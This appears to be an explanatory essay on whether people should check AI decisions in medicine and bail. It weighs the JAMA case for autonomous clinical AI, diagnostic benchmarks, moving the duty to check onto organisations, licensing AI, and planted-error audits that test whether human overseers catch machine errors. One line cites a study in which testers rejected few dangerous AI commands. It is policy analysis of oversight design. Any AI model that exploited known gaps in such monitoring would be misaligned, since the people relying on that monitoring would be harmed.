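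The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He was appealing to what patients want, but there is also some evidence about how well doctors perform. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes 120 simulated video consultations in which doctors played the patients. Experienced physicians did better than Google DeepMind's system, especially at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations.

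But most of the bail judges used their extra information badly, while child-protection staff seem to have used theirs well. Each job therefore needs its own test of whether people's knowledge of context justifies the duty.

The claim that people are owed reconsideration depends less on how accurate the system is. The encyclical warns that automated systems lack compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. A risk score may count a missed court date from ten years ago against a man who has since rebuilt his life.

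A critic could answer that designers can make a rule lenient, for example by having it ignore old offences, and that the rule would treat everyone alike, while a judge's mercy may depend on her mood or on who is standing in front of her. But a rule can't respond to a reason its designers never considered. The encyclical also treats mercy as a real political act, so a kind conversation with someone who has no power to change the result would not be enough.

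None of this requires a person to check every decision beforehand, because a person could also reconsider decisions on appeal. But appeals only help if people make them, and in the UnitedHealth case, the families allege that only about 0.2% of patients did. A forthcoming article by Pelled and Tavory, *The Duty to Care*, helps explain why. In a summary from Bar-Ilan University, they point out that patients are often anxious, confused or impaired, and depend on other people's judgement. The patients who most need a decision reconsidered may therefore be the least able to appeal.

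### The argument for letting the machine decide

The opposite case appeared in August 2026 in JAMA, the AMA's own journal. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Its argument is roughly:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
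2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it makes care worse.
4. Patients should get the best care available.
5. Doctors should therefore stop correcting AI at these tasks once it reaches that point.

The essay is mainly a prediction about which care will be best. The fourth premise, which few people would reject in the abstract, makes that prediction a reason to drop the duty. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

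Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. This is a good reason to check their evidence carefully. The AMA's members also have a financial interest, since their income depends on work that only doctors may do.

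#### Do machines already do better?

In one study that the essay cites, physicians judged 159 simulated consultations by doctors and by AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients. They rated AMIE's history-taking favourably 85% of the time and the doctors' 50%. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

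Microsoft published a larger test in Science in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with only a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions and orders tests while several simulated specialists debate the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
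| 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could use reference materials but worked alone. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the specialists and medical teams who would normally handle the difficult cases did not take part. So 36% is not an estimate of how often a hospital would diagnose these cases correctly.

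The emergency cases were more ordinary, but they were still written files. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that they included only patients who were later admitted to the hospital, and excluded those who went straight to intensive care. If a file didn't contain the answer to a question, the simulation could generate one. The test also didn't measure whether treatment was safe or how patients fared. Still, a gap of 33 points on ordinary cases is large, and the format is unlikely to explain all of it.

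In another Science study, which came closer to real practice, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of actual emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained an inflamed heart. The patients had already received their treatment, so the model's answers could not affect them.

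In a Lancet study, AMIE also talked to 98 real patients in Boston before their urgent primary care appointments. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one hallucination and clarified something in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%, and the clinic had already excluded emergencies. Libnanews' *AMIE* adds that physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of AMIE, which had neither the full medical record nor a physical examination. This gives some support to the AMA's point about context.

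The physician Sumant Ranji objects to how the essay measures success. Hospitals have tried for decades to improve quality by measuring processes, such as whether doctors order the recommended test. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he argues that some of these measures turned out to have little connection with patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

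The Kenyan AI advised clinicians rather than replacing them, so Emanuel's side could count it as another disappointing combination of people and AI. But Ranji's general point applies to most of the studies in the essay. A better diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works.

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone on patients. Regulators may require a supervising doctor because nobody has shown that care is safe without one, but that requirement prevents the trials that could show it. Trials could begin with tasks where errors do little harm and are noticed quickly.

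#### Will the gap widen?

Microsoft's data support the claim that AI will keep improving. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the difficult cases, and Microsoft's system of simulated specialists added about four points. Most of the ability came from the underlying model, so hospitals can expect improvements whenever a better model comes out.

The evidence that doctors lose skill is mixed, since the colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway disagreed. The essay also compares medicine with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997. For years afterwards the best teams combined people and computers, but by 2017 the computer alone was better than any such team. However, a chessboard shows both players everything relevant, while a doctor may know something about a patient that the machine was never given.

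#### Does correction make care worse?

The essay bases this claim on the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people made results worse on average when the AI already performed better than they did. A doctor who knows when the machine tends to fail might still improve on its results, so the average loss does not mean that every check does harm.

But this gets harder as machines improve. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite research on algorithm aversion to argue that highly trained experts are especially likely to reject good advice. Their claim is plausible when the software is much better than the doctors who check it. It is much weaker when the two are about equally good, or when the doctor checks only for information the software could not have had.

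#### What counts as the best care?

Whyte doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he calls an art. In the essay, he argues against the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided doctors to provide the highest tier of care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class".

Prasad, an oncologist who defends the essay, replies that the person who comforts a patient need not be the one who decides on the treatment. He suggests that oncologists spend perhaps 5% of their week on long conversations about the end of life, and that a nurse chosen for bedside manner could have many of them. This answers the worry about comfort, but it does not help a patient who wants to persuade someone that the treatment is wrong for her, because the nurse could not change it.

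### The argument for moving the duty to the organisation

A third group agrees that people are bad at catching machines' errors, but does not conclude that nobody should try. They want the organisation that uses or sells the machine to show that it is safe. Two legal and policy scholars, Ben Green and Nicholson Price, have developed the idea, Green for government algorithms and Price for medicine:

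1. Most people can't reliably catch a machine's errors under the conditions in which they work.
2. Rules that depend on them to do so create false security and let organisations avoid accountability.
3. Organisations can test, monitor and withdraw a machine, which its individual users can't.
4. Organisations should therefore have the duty to prevent harm from the machine's errors.

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, says much the same of doctors, and Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, call human watchfulness an unreliable safeguard. One reason is lack of time, and another is that some errors can't be seen in a single case. The Regulatory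 Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well in the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Comparing results across hospitals would reveal this error.

Some people oversee machines well, as a few of the bail judges did, but a safety rule has to work for whoever is on duty. Price would still let doctors do some of the oversight, provided that regulators and hospitals define their role narrowly and give them training and support.

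On false security, Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they kept the final decision. If judges can't tell which scores are wrong, their discretion is a poor reason to allow the scores. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes how the same arrangement affects a doctor. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the result, the patient may get needless and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

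Green proposes two stages instead. An agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public must then be able to review the justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the agency starts using the algorithm. Agency leaders, rather than front-line staff, would be accountable for the choice.

An agency that wants an algorithm could write a flattering justification for it, and public review can become as routine as a doctor clicking through recommendations. Public review still has an advantage over individual checking because outsiders have weeks to challenge one body of evidence, while a case worker may have seconds to challenge each result.

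Price's strongest reason for change is access to care. Suppose an AI can do some of an ophthalmologist's work in a town that has no ophthalmologist. If the rules require an ophthalmologist to double-check it, "you just lost the value of the tool", as he told Michigan Law. He wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to check random samples of its output after release. But small hospitals, where AI could extend care the most, often lack the expertise for testing and monitoring. Price therefore looks to regulators and national medical organisations to do more of this work.

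#### Licensing a machine like a doctor

Licensing is one way for a regulator to take on the duty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 medical AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model can attempt almost any task, so Bressman, Shachar and Stern asked in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) whether regulators should license it much as they license a clinician. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Alon Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter have endorsed the approach. Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether AI alone will give the best care, so people can support licensing without settling that question.

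*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* covers AI that makes decisions about care "without per-case clinician review", according to an excerpt posted by Hodges (2026). The paper argues that a shortage of clinicians is creating urgent demand for such AI.

Advocates have also drafted bills for US states. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that writes model laws, would create a new class of healthcare provider for AI, with an advisory board, a supervised testing scheme and state-funded payment. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would distinguish AI that informs from AI that acts alone, and preventive care from critical care. It would also forbid regulations from protecting the economic interests of human incumbents, such as doctors.

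*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, raises two difficulties with licensing AI, which are who would be responsible and whether regulators have enough expertise. A doctor has a reason to be careful because she would lose her living if she lost her licence. That threat doesn't work on software, so the penalty has to fall on a company, and lawmakers have to decide whether that is the developer of the model, the firm that adapted it or the clinic that uses it. Suspending a model could also close every clinic that relies on it, whereas a suspended doctor's colleagues can keep working.

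According to epocrates, payment and liability rules still mostly assume that a human is supervising. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI much as physicians are assessed. Axios described Utah as poised to see autonomous AI care take off with little regulation.

### Planted errors and the unusual case

A hospital that takes on the duty needs to know how many errors get past both its software and its staff. Price's random samples would help, but they contain few errors if the software is good. If the software fails on one scan in 200, a sample of 400 scans contains about two failures, too few to show whether doctors catch them.

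The hospital could instead plant errors by attaching a false "clear" result to old scans with known bleeds and mixing them into a doctor's normal work. A safeguard would reveal the test before anyone acted on the result. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Such tests can be revealing. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testers rejected only 13.6% of them.

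Suppose a doctor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. If she also catches 16 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 16 / 0.8 = 20 real errors, of which 4 got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If she catches only half of the real ones, there were 32 and 16 got through. The 80% is also uncertain, because catching 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%.

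Planted errors also give the doctor feedback she would otherwise lack and a reason to keep checking the machine's results. The hospital also has to count how often she rejects correct results, or she could pass the test by overriding everything.

People can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of. Taking individuals out of the process therefore raises the problem of who would notice a single case that is unlike the others.

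Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans are unusual. The software is right on 95% of ordinary scans and 40% of unusual ones, while a doctor is right on 85% of ordinary scans and 70% of unusual ones. The software alone would be right on 93.9% of all scans. If the doctor took over exactly the unusual ones, accuracy would rise to 94.5%, and six more patients in every thousand would get the right diagnosis. An audit of 400 random scans has a margin of error of more than two points either way, so the hospital could not detect this difference with one.

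The doctor can help only if she is selective. Taking over an unusual scan gains 30 percentage points and taking over an ordinary one loses 10, so she breaks even when she takes over three ordinary scans for each unusual one. If she takes over more ordinary scans than that, patients would do better if she never overrode the software.

The machine might select which cases need a person's judgment. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study at Cedars-Sinai in which an AI for virtual urgent care was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the study covered only simple complaints. A clinic with such a system would still need doctors for about a fifth of its patients. It would also need another safeguard for cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

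Nurses, patients and relatives may catch those cases if they can stop the machine and reach someone who can decide. A hospital could therefore keep the power to reject a recommendation without giving anyone the duty to check every one. People would step in when something struck them as odd, rather than approving hundreds of results an hour. This would miss errors that nobody notices, so the hospital would still have to audit the recommendations that nobody questioned.

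### Three cases

#### A routine insulin dose

People with type 2 diabetes often need several dose changes to find the right amount of insulin. In a 2023 randomised trial that the JAMA essay cites, patients who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days to reach the best dose, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care by physicians.

This is a good case for letting the machine decide. The task repeats, blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was right, and requiring a doctor to approve every change would bring back much of the delay. Two-minute daily reviews for 1,000 patients would take about 33 hours a day. However, the trial compared AI with ordinary care, so it does not show that a doctor who checked the AI would have made its doses worse. Ranji would also want to know whether patients avoided dangerous lows in blood sugar, not only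 how fast they reached the target.

The reasons for keeping a human duty to reject recommendations apply only weakly here. A clinician can answer for the decision to use the system and for the limits on how far it may change a dose. The patient knows the most important context, such as whether she is vomiting and can't eat, and can refuse the dose herself. The clinic or the manufacturer is best placed to watch for a pattern of harmful doses. But a confused or very ill patient may not be able to object, so the system needs a way to alert a person when readings stop or look strange.

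#### A bail decision

The JAMA essay is about medicine, but its reasoning seems to apply to bail too. Compared with the algorithm, the judges' decisions led to about 24 more people missing court or being arrested again for every 1,000 defendants released.

Bail also shows the limits of that reasoning. How much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted is a political question, which a more accurate prediction doesn't settle. A defendant may also have a claim to be heard by the person who jails him, even if the hearing doesn't improve the prediction. Leo lists decisions affecting freedom among those that need human oversight.

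Green's proposal suits the political question well, because a legislature could debate in public how much risk is acceptable, as Kentucky's did when it set its cut-off. The proposal is less helpful in the case of the man with an unusual excuse.

A court could let the algorithm release people but require a judge to decide before anyone is detained, much as California lets software help review insurance claims but leaves denials to professionals. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. If judges spent all their time on those cases, a five-minute hearing could last about half an hour. Whether more time would improve their decisions is unknown, but they might at least learn something about a defendant before deciding whether to jail him.

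#### An emergency the machine has never met

A factory fire could release a new mixture of chemicals and send people to a hospital with a combination of symptoms that appears in no medical record. If the hospital's software recommends the usual treatment for smoke inhalation, its average accuracy is little evidence that the recommendation is right, because none of the cases used to calculate that average was like this one.

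The doctor may not know better, since she has never seen such a case either. A condition that is rare for her may be familiar to a model trained on far more cases than she will ever see, as with the patient whose lupus explained his heart trouble. Microsoft's system outperformed doctors most on the difficult cases, many of which a generalist would seldom see. The doctor's advantage is that she can find out things that are not in the record, by examining the patients, telephoning the factory, and noticing that the ones who got the usual treatment are getting worse.

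The JAMA essay leaves some room for a doctor to reject the software's recommendation. It mentions studies in which physicians matched or beat AI on cases with atypical features, and tests in which language models behaved unpredictably. An organisation can prepare by naming someone with the authority to suspend the software and by having staff practise without it. If it has relied on the software for years and done neither, a doctor who has the duty to take over may have lost the skill to do so, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. If the machine has to act within seconds, as an aircraft's controls do, a last-minute override may not protect anyone.

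### Where the sides disagree

Part of the dispute is factual, and trials could settle it. A trial could randomly assign suitable patients to AI alone, a doctor alone, or both, and compare their health, complications and experience of care. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which patients use MAI-DxO alongside their standard treatment. It should show how well the system works with real patients, but doctors will still provide the treatment, so it can't show what happens without them.

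The evidence that individuals oversee machines badly is much stronger than the evidence that organisations would do it well. If the former employees' account is right, naviHealth had the data and the authority to correct its algorithm's errors but instead pressed staff to match the algorithm's estimates. Green proposes having outsiders approve the system, and the Pope wants something similar on a larger scale. He told the scientists at the Vatican that the most urgent challenge was to build institutions that put ethical principles into practice, according to AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*.

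Other disagreements would remain whatever an experiment found. Suppose everyone accepted that involving judges in bail decisions leads to 24 more cases of misconduct per 1,000 releases. Someone who values decisions only for their results would remove the judges. Someone who thinks nobody should go to jail without a person hearing their case might accept 24 more cases, though probably not 240. Both the defendants and the people harmed by the extra crimes would be entitled to a say in that choice.

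The sides also disagree about what to compare the machine with. In using the phrase "economy class", Wachter assumes a patient who could otherwise have seen a doctor with AI, while Price has in mind one who would otherwise have seen nobody. Software somewhat worse than a specialist could help that second patient a great deal, and a rule that a specialist must check it would remove that benefit. But if governments accept unsupervised software for poor and remote places, they may feel less pressure to send doctors there. Some people would object to that two-tier system even if it left every patient healthier.
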